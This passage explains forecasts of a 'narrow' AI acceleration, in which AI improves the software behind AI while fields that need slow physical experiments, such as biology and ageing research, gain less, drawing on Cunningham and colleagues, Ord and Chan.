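Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The software loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI, requires only narrow capabilities.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes models 50% better at optimising software. The first doubling also makes them 20% better at running a biology laboratory, the second 10%, the third 5%, and so on. Their software skill can then keep accelerating even though their laboratory skill never improves by as much as 50% in total. Something like this could happen if programming had plenty of automatic tests to learn from and biology had very few. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited computing power might not be enough for current kinds of model to master work whose quality no program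 can score.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term. They would expect it in software, games and mathematics, and perhaps in computational chemistry, with slower progress in messier fields. The division would be somewhat blurry, because skills that help with one kind of checkable problem often help with others. Mathematics already seems to benefit in this way.

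Slower fields would still get something from a narrow explosion. If software became a thousand times more efficient, a biologist could run a thousand times as many copies of a model that was already useful. But thought can only partly replace experiments, so even an infinite supply of thought of the same quality might yield only a few-fold gain. Chan and colleagues concede that even systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

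The gains could spread further if the narrow work led to a better way of learning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to score well on tests might come across algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Such algorithms would be especially valuable where results are scarce. A model that learned as much from 20 mice as current methods learn from 2,000 would get more out of every experiment on ageing, although the mice would still take about two years to grow old.
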